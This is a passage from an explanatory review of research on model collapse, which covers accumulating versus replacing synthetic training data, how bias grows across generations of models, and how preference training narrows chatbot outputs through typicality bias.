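| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The numbers are multiples of the first model's error. A larger dataset accounts for much of the improvement, but the error stays bounded only if the old data is kept.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, provided the datasets are large. When earlier data is discarded, the error again grows in proportion to the number of generations.

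The bound is compatible with *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, because the two results make different assumptions about the generator. *Strong Model Collapse* treats the generator's flaw as fixed, so a constant share of synthetic data keeps the error above a minimum. In the accumulation theorem, the generator's only flaw is noise from a limited sample, so E₁ falls towards zero as T grows. The theorem is the better guide if a model's errors are mostly random, and *Strong Model Collapse* is more relevant if they are systematic.

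The set-up also leaves out the problem of losing rare content. Every generation uses the original inputs and only the labels are synthetic, so no kind of input can disappear. The theorem bounds the error averaged over all inputs, so the error on a small group can still be large.

### Small models trained on accumulated data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained sequences of language models from scratch, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was machine-written. Loss on test stories rose with each generation when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to the earlier data, at sampling temperatures of both 1.0 and 0.3. Under replacement, loss rose faster at the lower temperature, which fits the earlier evidence on sharpening.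 When the researchers enlarged the purely synthetic dataset to match the size of the accumulated one, the models still got worse, but more slowly.

For a diffusion model of the shapes of drug molecules, test loss again stayed roughly constant over eight generations when synthetic data was added to the earlier data. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, almost all the damage came with the first model trained on it, and later generations added little.

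Kazdan et al. then took the settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used as warnings and reran them with accumulation. For the one-dimensional bell curve they proved that the expected variance settles at

σ₀² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

where n is the number of samples per generation. With 100 samples, this is 98.4% of the original variance, whereas a typical run under replacement eventually loses almost all of it.

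They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers. The loss on real data rose when synthetic answers replaced the originals but remained stable when synthetic answers were added to the originals. These models are much larger than OPT-125M, so the benefit of keeping the original data is not limited to tiny models.

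### A fixed training budget

A practical problem with full accumulation is that every model must train on more data than the last. Kazdan et al. therefore tested a version in which all the data stays in a growing pool but each model trains on a random subset of constant size. They tried it in five settings, including language-model fine-tuning and pre-training on TinyStories. The loss rose more slowly than under replacement but faster than under full accumulation, and it usually levelled off at a higher value than under full accumulation. No proof yet explains why it levels off.

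Keeping the training subset a constant size matters more for rare documents than for the average. After ten generations of equal size, the original data makes up a tenth of the pool, so a subset as large as the original corpus has a one-in-ten chance of including any particular original document. The document stays in the pool, but if it is the only record of a fact, most models trained at that point will not have that fact in their training data unless an earlier model reproduced it.

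Kazdan et al. also asked whether the number of real examples or their share of the data matters more. They fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 2 model on many mixtures of real and synthetic data and found that both matter. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 synthetic ones reduced the loss. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always did harm, and a small dataset of only real examples could beat a mixture with ten times as many real examples. They still consider collapse unlikely on the real web, where new human data keeps arriving and developers filter out poor material. The experiments included neither new human data nor filtering.

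### What accumulation needs in order to work

Accumulation is not a guarantee by itself. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable. The usual training of a language model is an approximation to it. They proved that under accumulation every model stays close to the original distribution, even as the real share of the data falls towards zero, if a few conditions hold:

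- Every model in the family gives some probability to the same set of outcomes.
- A small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the model.
- The data carries information about every parameter.
- The number of samples per generation grows at least as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations, which is a very mild demand.

They also constructed cases in which accumulation fails. In one, the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model, fitted to n samples, matches this distribution closely but places a probability on the order of 1/n on a stray region between 2 and 3. However large n is, there is a fixed chance that at least one of the n samples the model generates lands in that region. The fitting procedure can also choose models with an extremely narrow spike at any point there. A spike on the stray sample makes the training data so probable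 that the procedure selects that model over an accurate one. The second model is then badly wrong, although half its training data is real.

Barzilai and Shamir give examples that refute the claim that accumulation always prevents collapse, but they call these examples artificial. They think such failures occur only in models that change abruptly when their parameters change slightly, and they expect neural networks to satisfy the paper's conditions at least approximately.

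Even where it applies, the positive theorem does not rule out losing the rarest items. It bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, by a constant divided by n, ignoring a logarithmic factor. An item that occurs about once in n samples could become a hundred times rarer while adding less than 4/n to this divergence. The theorem therefore protects items that make up a fixed share of a growing dataset, but not necessarily those seen only once.

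Accumulation can also fail at an earlier step. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) consider systems that select the most relevant variables, such as a few genes out of thousands, before fitting a model. When earlier models supply the labels, the ranking of variables can drift until the selection drops a relevant one, and no later fitting can recover it. Accumulation prevents this only if the relevant variables still rank above the others in the pooled data. If the ranking has reversed, more data of the same kind reinforces the wrong order.

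### How long total collapse would take

Schaeffer and colleagues make another argument that doesn't depend on accumulation at all. Even under replacement, they say, collapse would take far too long to matter. They use the histogram model from the previous section and give the expected number of generations until a single item remains as

generations ∝ D · H

D is the number of samples per generation, and H is the entropy of the original data, which is high when probability is spread evenly over many items. For N equally common items, the paper gives D·log N. Since public text amounts to roughly a quadrillion tokens, the paper concludes that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

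The entropy factor overstates the time to total collapse when there are many different items. Every item in the histogram process is a copy of one in the previous generation. Population geneticists use the same model for genes, and in it the expected time until all D copies descend from one ancestor is about 2D generations. The expected time to total collapse can't exceed this, however varied the original data was. With a quadrillion items, the limit is still about two quadrillion generations, so the conclusion about total collapse still holds.

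The argument offers no reassurance about rare items. In the same histogram, many items seen only once disappear in the first generation, however large the dataset. In the corpus of 100,000 biographies, total collapse could take as long as 200,000 generations, but the feature found in 100 of them would have an even chance of being gone after about 290 generations. This is because the time to total collapse depends on the size of the dataset, while the time to lose an item depends on how many copies of it there are. Schaeffer and colleagues recognise that someone may care about earlier losses and also simulate how quickly entropy falls. But entropy summarises the whole distribution, so it does not show which items have gone.

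The long timescale also assumes unsharpened sampling and a model that can fit its data perfectly. Sharpening quickly removes variety at any sample size, so even a quadrillion tokens would not prevent the loss.

### Large pre-training experiments with synthetic text

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to what developers do, because they mix synthetic and natural text in a single large training run. The most systematic is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, in which Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text was unfiltered English web text from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in a clear, Wikipedia-like style, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from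 the web.

At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same validation loss (the loss on held-out text) five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone had no such advantage. A finer search found that the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. Textbook chapters were riskier. Among models with a billion parameters, those trained on one-third textbook chapters overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but those trained on two-thirds textbook chapters remained worse.

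Kang and colleagues also extrapolated their results to unlimited data and model size. Every mixture that included synthetic text had a lower projected loss than web text alone. This goes against the prediction that even a small synthetic share must eventually hold a model back, although the projection reaches far beyond the models they trained. Some of the gain may also come from cleaning up poor pages. The researchers liken Wikipedia-style rephrasing to an aggressive quality filter, and they had not applied such a filter to the natural text they used as a baseline.

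Generating the text with a better model did not reliably solve the remaining problems. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters produced more useful rephrasings than the 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version was no better, and its Wikipedia-style text was consistently worse. Large models also tolerated a high share of synthetic data less well than small ones did. Both findings give some reason to doubt that the damage will fade as models improve.

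The experiments provide a little evidence about rare content. Synthetic text covered a slightly narrower range of words than Common Crawl. Models had a higher loss on words that were common in the test texts but rare or missing in training, such as the Danish "hvor" and the Turkish "dön". No training set, including natural text, covered all of these words, and Common Crawl's wider vocabulary did not give it a better average score. A developer choosing a mixture by validation loss would therefore have accepted the narrower vocabulary.

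Other teams have used rephrasing in larger or more data-efficient training. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and trillion-token datasets, and acknowledges that researchers still do not fully understand when synthetic data works. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes 300-million-parameter models trained on web documents together with many rephrasings of each. The original documents appear in both the real and the synthetic data streams, so the rephrasings add to the real data instead of replacing it. The rephrased documents average 708 tokens, against 1,243 for the originals. The shorter versions may omit detail as well as padding, and whether a model learns an unusual detail found only in the original still depends on how often it sees that version.

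All of these experiments cover a single generation, so they cannot show whether losses build up over several.

### The loss that the sceptics expect

Schaeffer and colleagues mostly agree with the researchers they criticise about rare content. They write that "real tail data and modes will be lost", but that it is unclear how much will be lost and how fast. They expect subgroups of the population to bear much of the harm, and they say the loss of diversity is a problem that deserves the attention now given to catastrophic scenarios.

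The work on accumulation itself contains evidence of this loss. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on 200,000 celebrity photographs. Accumulation greatly slowed the decline, but the test error kept rising. The later models still produced both men and women, but they no longer seemed to generate glasses and other accessories, even though every original photograph remained in the training data. These simple models blur fine detail in any case, so the result may exaggerate what a modern image generator would lose.

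The theorems do not show how common such losses would be. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no work connecting any definition of collapse other than average error to how data accumulates or disappears over time. Proofs and experiments support their confidence that error will stay bounded, but their forecast for the tail includes no estimated rate. They also acknowledge a reason for caution, since filling the web with poor synthetic text before anyone has measured the damage could limit how much later models improve.

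## The case that bias grows before average scores fall

Most of the evidence so far concerns rare items or average error, but researchers who study fairness worry about the balance between groups that are all common. If 30% of the engineers in a corpus of biographies are women, women engineers are far from rare. Models could keep producing them indefinitely while their share falls with every generation.

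These researchers claim that recursive training enlarges skews already in the data, and that this growth begins before average scores fall. The two claims need separate evidence. Both hold in some experiments, but in others the skew stayed the same or shrank.

### Drift and sharpening

Sampling error changes a skew without favouring either side. Suppose each generation under replacement produces 1,000 new biographies of engineers. The expected share of women stays at 30%, but the actual share typically moves up or down by about 1.5 percentage points per generation, starting from wherever the last generation ended. As in the histogram model described earlier, the drift stops only when one group remains, and there is a 70% chance that this group is the men. With a million biographies per generation, the typical movement is only about 0.05 points, so drift is a minor concern for large datasets.

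Sharpening pushes the share in one direction. For a choice between two options, the effect is easiest to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Sampling at a temperature of τ multiplies the log-odds by 1/τ, so a temperature of 0.8 multiplies them by 1.25. A share of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. One round of sampling changes them to −1.06, a share of 26%. If the next model learns the 26% exactly and runs at the same temperature, the log-odds are multiplied by 1.25 again.

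| Synthetic rounds | Women's share under replacement | Women's share of the pool under accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 26% | 28% |
| 2 | 21% | 26% |
| 3 | 16% | 25% |
| 4 | 11% | 24% |
| 5 | 7% | 23% |

The accumulation column assumes that every round adds a batch as large as the original data. Keeping the old data greatly slows the decline but does not stop it. Without new human data, the pool's share would fall to about 10% after 100 rounds. The accumulation theorems in the previous section don't rule out this decline, because sharpening is a systematic flaw rather than random noise.

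These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, since they assume that every model learns its data perfectly and that gender depends on a single choice that the rest of the text leaves open. If a prompt already indicates the gender, for instance with a woman's name, the model gives that gender a probability close to 1 and sharpening barely changes it. The danger is greatest where the context gives few clues and the model relies on its overall estimate of how common each group is.

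### Why average scores can miss the change

Average accuracy can even rise as a skew grows. Suppose the models in the example have to guess the gender of real engineers from text that gives no clue. A model that guesses "woman" 30% of the time is right about 58% of the engineers, since it gets 30% of the women and 70% of the men right. After five generations under replacement, the model guesses "woman" only 7% of the time. Its overall accuracy rises to about 67%, but its accuracy on women falls to 7%.

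Perplexity on real text gets only slightly worse. If a biography is about 80 tokens long and one of those tokens determines the gender, the fall from 30% to 7% raises perplexity by about 0.3%. A small improvement elsewhere in the text would hide this increase.

### What keeps a skew within limits

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) derived a condition under which bias stops growing. They considered a model that tags photographs. Some people post photos online that the model has tagged, others tag theirs by hand, and the developer later collects both kinds to train a new version.

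They give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether the person is a nurse or a doctor. Twice as many are nurses as doctors. A classifier that always picks the likelier label calls them all nurses, so the next training set has too many people labelled as nurses. A classifier that labels a random two-thirds of the photographs "nurse" is less accurate (56% against 67%) but preserves the ratio.

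Amplification therefore stays limited when a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if, on average, the skew in the model's outputs stays within a margin δ of the skew in whatever data it learned from. Suppose that each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. They prove that, if δ does not grow as the dataset does, the skew in the outputs never moves further from its original level than

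((m + k) / m) · δ

After many rounds, let M be how far the skew has moved in the model's outputs and D how far it has moved in the training data. The model adds at most δ to the skew it learns from the data, so M ≤ D + δ. Only the model-labelled share of the data has moved, so D = M · k/(m + k). Combining the two gives the limit, M ≤ δ(m + k)/m.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 lowers any minority's share by at most about 5 points per round, so δ is about 5 points in the engineer example. If people write half of each new batch, the theorem limits the total fall to 10 points, and the models' output settles at about 20% women. If people write only a fifth, the limit is 25 points and the output settles at about 8%. With no new human data, m is zero and the theorem sets no limit.

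Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three tasks. In each, the model labelled either half or 80% of the new data. In the mildest case, the skew grew very slightly while the average score improved. An image classifier learned from small pictures, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by 0.3 points when it labelled half of the new data and by 0.8 points when it labelled 80%. Accuracy improved by 2.4 and 1.6 points respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold.

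The effect was much larger in a task of labelling the people and objects in photographs of activities. Among activities for which 60% to 80% of the human labels were female, such as cooking, the average was about 70%. The first model, trained only on human labels, already labelled 90% of the people in these activities as female. After 16 rounds of feedback, the figure was 95% or 97%, depending on the share of model-made labels. For activities with mostly male labels, the male share rose in the same way. Most of the distortion came from the first model's tendency to pick the most likely label, and feedback added to it.

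The third task, completing sentences with a small version of GPT-2, isolates the effect of sharpening most clearly. Two series of models differed only in how they generated text. One used top-p sampling with a 90% cut-off, which stays fairly close to the model's own probabilities, and the other used ten-way beam search, which sharpens much more strongly. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the theoretical limit, and they suspect that the calibration condition fails when a language model uses beam search.

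They also counted toxic completions, and here the bias grew towards less toxic text. About 23% of the original texts were toxic, compared with only 14.5% of the first models' completions. In later models, the figure stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. Amplification makes whatever the model already favours more common, which can mean less harmful text.

As a remedy, Taori and Hashimoto trained the beam-search models five times as long, so that the models memorised their data and reproduced its proportions. Quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8 per text. This is a good check of the theory, but perplexity on test texts rose from 32 to 599, which makes the method a poor way to build a language model.

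### Groups that disappear from generated images

In those experiments, the photographs and prompts always came from the original data, and only the labels or completions came from models. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, also studied the effect of taking the images from earlier models. They trained an image generator and a classifier on real data, then built chains of successors. In one kind of chain, the first generator supplied all the images and each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels. In the other, each generator also learned from its predecessor's images. In the main experiments, new synthetic data replaced the earlier data.

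On two sets of handwritten or photographed digits, coloured to create two artificial groups, synthetic labels alone lowered accuracy by 10% to 15% over 40 generations and widened the gap between the groups' error rates. The damage was faster when the images were synthetic too. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifiers had to predict whether human annotators had rated a face as attractive. Accuracy fell by 15%, and one group disappeared from the generated faces within ten generations.

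The group that disappeared, men, made up about 42% of the original photographs, so recursive training can eliminate a large group, not only a rare one. Wyllie and colleagues treat men as the disadvantaged group here because annotators rated them attractive much less often than women. But the result is limited evidence of how a skew grows in a model that otherwise works well, because the first classifiers were already weak and the generated images became useless as training data somewhere between the first and fifth generations. A classifier also counted the men and women, and its counts may have become less reliable as the faces deteriorated.

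The direction of the change was hard to predict. On one set of digits, the generators ended up producing shapes like an 8, which shifted the balance between the two labels but barely changed it between the colour groups. With FairFace, a collection of faces more evenly balanced by race and gender, the generated images deteriorated badly while the groups kept their shares.

A developer could easily miss these losses. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier in the label-only chains against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was nearly 100% and fairness nearly perfect. The losses appeared only when they scored the classifiers against the original human labels.

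They also tried a repair based on algorithmic reparation, a framework that Davis, Williams and Yang proposed in 2021. Most work on fairness tries to equalise error rates or outcomes between groups. Algorithmic reparation would instead use models to redress past discrimination, which can mean deliberately unequal treatment or not using a model at all. Wyllie and colleagues simulated one small part of this idea by making the training batches representative:

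1. The software draws 25% more images than the batch needs (33% for one dataset).
2. Classifiers assign each image a group and a label.
3. The software fills an equal quota for every combination of group and label.
4. If a combination runs short, random images from the rest of the draw fill the gap.

In the label-only chains, the quotas reduced unfairness on three of the four datasets. They failed on FairFace because the first generator produced too few faces of most races for them to work. When generators learned from each other's images, applying the quotas to their training preserved more balance than applying them to the classifiers. On CelebA, this still did not equalise the groups, and it reduced accuracy somewhat.

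The method can only select from what the models still produce. It may also repeatedly pick the same kinds of rare image, which exposes them to more rounds of model error. When half the training data was real, performance and fairness were much better to begin with, and the quotas made less difference.

### "Fairness collapse" in a language model

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) makes the most direct case that bias grows before average scores fall. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies split equally among 28 professions. They then ran five rounds in which the newest synthetic biographies replaced the previous ones.

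They generated the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so humans had still written nearly half of the text. In few-shot generation, it wrote a new biography after reading three human examples. The researchers also compared training the same model further in every round with restarting each round from a common starting point. As a control, they kept training the model on the human biographies.

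Their main measure is the opportunity gap. The model reads a real biography and chooses between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The gap for nurses is the difference between the percentages of male and female nurses it identifies correctly. The overall gap is the root mean square of the gaps for all 28 professions, in percentage points, which gives extra weight to the largest gaps. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law and medicine, where guessing would score about 25%.

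| Training | Overall gap, by round | Final MMLU | Final accuracy on professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies, first round (starting point) | 13.2 | 42% | 80% |
| Same model continued, seeded | 15.8, 15.4, 15.9, 20.4, 19.4 | 32% | 77% |
| Same model continued, few-shot | 16.4, 18.8, 15.6, 13.9, 13.5 | 25% | 72% |
| Restarted each round, seeded | 17.5, 17.4, 14.2, 18.3, 17.9 | 39% | 78% |
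| Restarted each round, few-shot | 16.4, 16.4, 18.2, 19.7, 18.9 | 37% | 82% |
| Human biographies, four more rounds (control) | 12.6, 11.3, 12.4, 12.6 | 35% | 74% |

The results of the first synthetic round support the claim well. The gap grew by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four arrangements, while MMLU scores fell by at most 1.6 points and did not fall in one arrangement.

Later rounds support the claim less clearly. Proskurina and colleagues write that general performance remained comparatively stable, but in the models that trained continuously, MMLU scores fell from 42% to 32% or to the level of guessing, so running the benchmark would have revealed a problem. The researchers also stress that perplexity improved throughout, from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded version. They measured it on each round's own training data, so the improvement shows only that each model could easily predict its latest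 synthetic text. Perplexity on held-out human biographies might have risen.

The control, a model trained five times on human biographies, is the best evidence that the synthetic text, and not just repeated training, enlarged the gap. The other model was trained once on human biographies and four times on seeded synthetic ones. Their MMLU scores are nearly equal, at 35% for the control and 34% for the other model, so most of the general decline seems to come from repeated training on a narrow kind of text. But the gap is 12.6 points in the control and 20.4 in the model trained on synthetic text. That model is also better at naming professions, with 82% accuracy against 74%, so a developer who looked only at that score would have preferred the more biased model.

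In the few-shot version with continued training, the gap rose from 13.2 to 18.8 by the second round and then returned almost to where it started. This return was not a recovery, because over the five rounds accuracy on professions fell from 80% to 72% and MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. A gap between groups can shrink because the model has become worse at recognising the group it used to favour, so the gap stops being a useful warning once the model is getting worse overall.

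In the seeded version with continued training, the gender gaps for attorneys and nurses widened in line with familiar stereotypes. The model at first recognised male attorneys 21 points more often than female ones, and by the fifth round the difference was 49 points. Its only other option was paralegal, so it was increasingly mistaking female attorneys for paralegals. For nurses, where the other option was physician, the gap in favour of women grew from 9 to 43 points. The gaps for other professions changed erratically. For fashion and other models, the gap went from 7 points in favour of men to 21 in favour of women, then to 24 in favour of men.

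Swings of that size suggest considerable noise, and the published tables give no margins of error. Training the original Qwen model on human biographies, before any synthetic data was used, had also raised the overall gap from 10.3 to 13.2 points, about as much as the smallest increase in the first synthetic round. Most of the other measures of bias moved in the same direction. In the seeded version with continued training, the score on SoFA, a benchmark of social stereotypes, doubled. On another benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence rose from 58% to 61% in the first round but ended at 56%.

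The experiment is good evidence that synthetic text can widen a gender gap at an early stage. It does not show how large the effect would be in commercial training, because it used one small model, one kind of text and one pair of groups, and it neither accumulated nor filtered data.

### Political slant in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in political bias. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, then trained ten further generations under replacement. The models continued the articles in 64-token blocks, as in the OPT-125M experiment. A separate classifier labelled the political leaning of their output.

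Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 wrote right-leaning continuations for 46.8% of the articles. Fine-tuning on the balanced real articles raised the figure to 53.7%, and recursive training raised it to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth generation before it levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning continuations had almost disappeared by the peak. In one article about immigration, the models replaced "undocumented immigrant" with "illegal immigrants" from the first fine-tuned model onwards.

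The balanced articles had no overall slant to amplify, so the skew must have come from what GPT-2 had learned earlier. A developer who balances the new training data may therefore still see an old skew grow. The experiment's set-up also made growth likely, because Wang and colleagues generated text deterministically so that others could reproduce it. Deterministic generation usually means always picking the most likely token, which is the most extreme form of sharpening.

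This study doesn't show that bias grew before quality fell, because an index of the text's coherence declined gradually over the same generations. By the tenth, the articles were largely incoherent. Perplexity still kept falling because repetitive text is easy to predict, so it was a misleading measure of quality here, much as it was for the synthetic biographies.

Wang and colleagues argue that bias amplification and model collapse are separate problems that need separate remedies. As evidence, they compared changes in GPT-2's 9,216 feed-forward output neurons with changes in slant and in text quality across 66 fine-tuned versions of the model. The neurons associated with changes in slant were largely different from those associated with changes in text quality. These are correlations, so they don't establish that either set of neurons caused the changes.

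The tests of remedies are more informative. Preserving some real articles in each generation's training data controlled both collapse and bias amplification when the original articles were balanced, but it did not stop bias from growing when they all came from centrist outlets. In the October 2024 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues reported that preservation and accumulation both effectively reduced bias amplification as well as collapse. In the May 2025 version, they emphasise that bias can grow even when collapse is under control.

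### Experiments in which bias did not grow

Results from image experiments are much less uniform. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced between 0% and 100% of the photographs in two captioned collections with images that Stable Diffusion had made from the same captions. They then trained models to match images with text and to write captions. They ran only one round of training on synthetic images, so the experiment tests whether such images introduce more bias, but not whether bias builds up over generations.

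In searches for the image that matches a caption, the gap in success between age groups widened as the synthetic share rose, while the gap between men and women narrowed and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of all the experiments on matching images with text showed no clear trend. For one of the two captioning models, a classifier could more easily infer a person's skin tone from the captions, even with the obvious words removed. This leakage, measured relative to human captions, rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for that model and ended where it started for the other.

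Overall search performance barely changed with the share of synthetic images. The age gap still grew, which is another case of a growing gap that was not visible in the average, but the gender gap shrank.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results. First, Stable Diffusion often blurred faces in images of several people, which removes the features a model could use to learn about gender or age. If so, better image generators could bring the bias back. Second, the original photographs were already very unbalanced, so synthetic images with a similar imbalance would leave the overall skew unchanged. For example, the validation set for one collection had 3,166 images of lighter-skinned people and 318 of darker-skinned people.

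Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, ran up to ten generations, keeping the original images and adding those from the latest few generators. On coloured digits, most classifiers became slightly more accurate and slightly fairer on the standard measures. Accuracy on the worst-served subgroups varied much more, improving for some classifiers and declining for others. Starting with an uneven distribution of colours did not make the outcome clearly worse.

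On a harder set of small photographs, the accuracy gap between subgroups shrank for every classifier trained from scratch, but the smallest classifier also lost up to 20% of its accuracy. The generated images were poor, and a classifier can look fairer when it fails on more pictures of every kind, as with the few-shot biographies. When Zhang and colleagues started from classifiers with general training on photographs, both accuracy and fairness more often declined. In a third experiment, all the classifiers came to rely less on misleading backgrounds, though the generated images made some less accurate.

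To explain the differences, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that each generation multiplies the bias by some factor, so bias grows if the factor is above one and shrinks if it is below. They think the factor depends on the dataset, how well the classifier resists bias, the quality of the generated images and how unevenly the generator covers the data. They did not estimate it, so the conjecture does not predict whether bias will grow or shrink.

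Language models do not always amplify their own tendencies either. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and repeatedly trained new copies of the starting model on text from their predecessors. An "idempotent" operation changes nothing further when repeated. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points from the fourth round onwards as amplification.

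Traits grew stronger in 12 of 270 trials when the models learned from generated documents. With chat responses, amplification was also rare and very fragile. Superstitious optimism grew after training on 24 initial examples but almost disappeared after training on 26. Models with amplified traits usually became less coherent too, and one eventually answered in strings of lucky emojis. With more data, the traits stayed about as strong, in some runs for 20 rounds.

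These results weaken any general claim that models strengthen whatever they learn from each other, but they are less direct evidence about social bias. Roe and colleagues deliberately added strong traits that affected most answers. A gender skew appears in proportions across many answers, so a change from 30% to 20% might not make any single answer look different.

### The conditions for growth

The way people select a model's outputs seems to matter most. Taori and Hashimoto's GPT-2 test is the clearest evidence, because its two series differed only in selection method. Wang and colleagues' deterministic generation fits the same explanation. Proskurina and colleagues' results fit less well, because they sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which would lower a 30% share only to 28% in one round. Sharpening is therefore probably not the whole reason for the early jump in the gender gap. Training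 itself can exaggerate an association, as it did in the activity-labelling model before any synthetic data was used.

Training the same model continuously can also make a tendency grow. Roe and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. In each round, they treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's answers as rejected. The traits grew reliably when each round continued from the previous model, and mostly stopped growing when every round restarted from the original. This setup is close to a worst case because it explicitly rewards distance from the original model, but companies do repeatedly update chatbots based on user preferences. The biography results support the idea less strongly, because continued training produced the largest gap with seeded generation, but the restarted models produced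 the largest gap with few-shot generation.

New human data limits the growth of bias if it is balanced on the attribute in question and makes up a substantial share of every training round. Old human data helps less as the synthetic pool grows. A developer who keeps all the data from earlier rounds but generates new data at a low temperature could see bias grow steadily while average error barely changes.

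Bias tends not to grow when the context makes clear which group an example belongs to, when outputs stay close to the proportions in the training data, or when the model's errors affect all groups about equally. In the last case, the gap between groups may shrink because everyone gets worse results. To tell these outcomes apart, developers need to track each group's accuracy as well as the gap, and measure both against the original human data.

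## The case that outputs are narrowing for reasons other than recursive training

A chatbot can keep giving the same answer even if it was never trained on another model's output. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet 100 times to name a US state. It answered "California" 95 times and named only one other state.

Many researchers attribute this kind of repetition to mode collapse during post-training, which turns a base model (one fresh from pre-training) into an assistant. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reports that earlier research points to post-training more consistently than to any other cause. Millions of people then use the same few assistants, so the same answers spread widely.

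### How preference training narrows a model

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) described lower diversity as a known effect of this training that can be useful or harmful.

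Let π(y) be the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to some prompt, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training maximises

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π, π_base)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance between distributions mentioned earlier, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π\*(y) = π_base(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the first expression turns it into

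β·log Z − β·KL(π, π\*)

The divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise. The ideal chatbot is therefore the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

When β is small, small differences in reward can greatly change how likely answers are. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's and β is 0.05, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 7.4. Some of this narrowing is intended, because the answers that become less likely include wrong, rude and useless ones.

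Zhang and colleagues identify a further cause, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar text and judge easily understood text to be truer and better. If raters do this too, the reward contains a bonus for text that the base model already considers likely:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π_base(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for π\* gives

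π\*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. A γ above one sharpens the base model's distribution over them, as a temperature of 1/γ would. The table shows the effect on four equally good jokes.

| Joke | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 68% | 93% |
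| B | 30% | 25% | 7% |
| C | 15% | 6% | 0.2% |
| D | 5% | 0.7% | 0.001% |

With no typicality bias, α would be zero and the four jokes would keep their original shares.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of rated chatbot answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure predictability.

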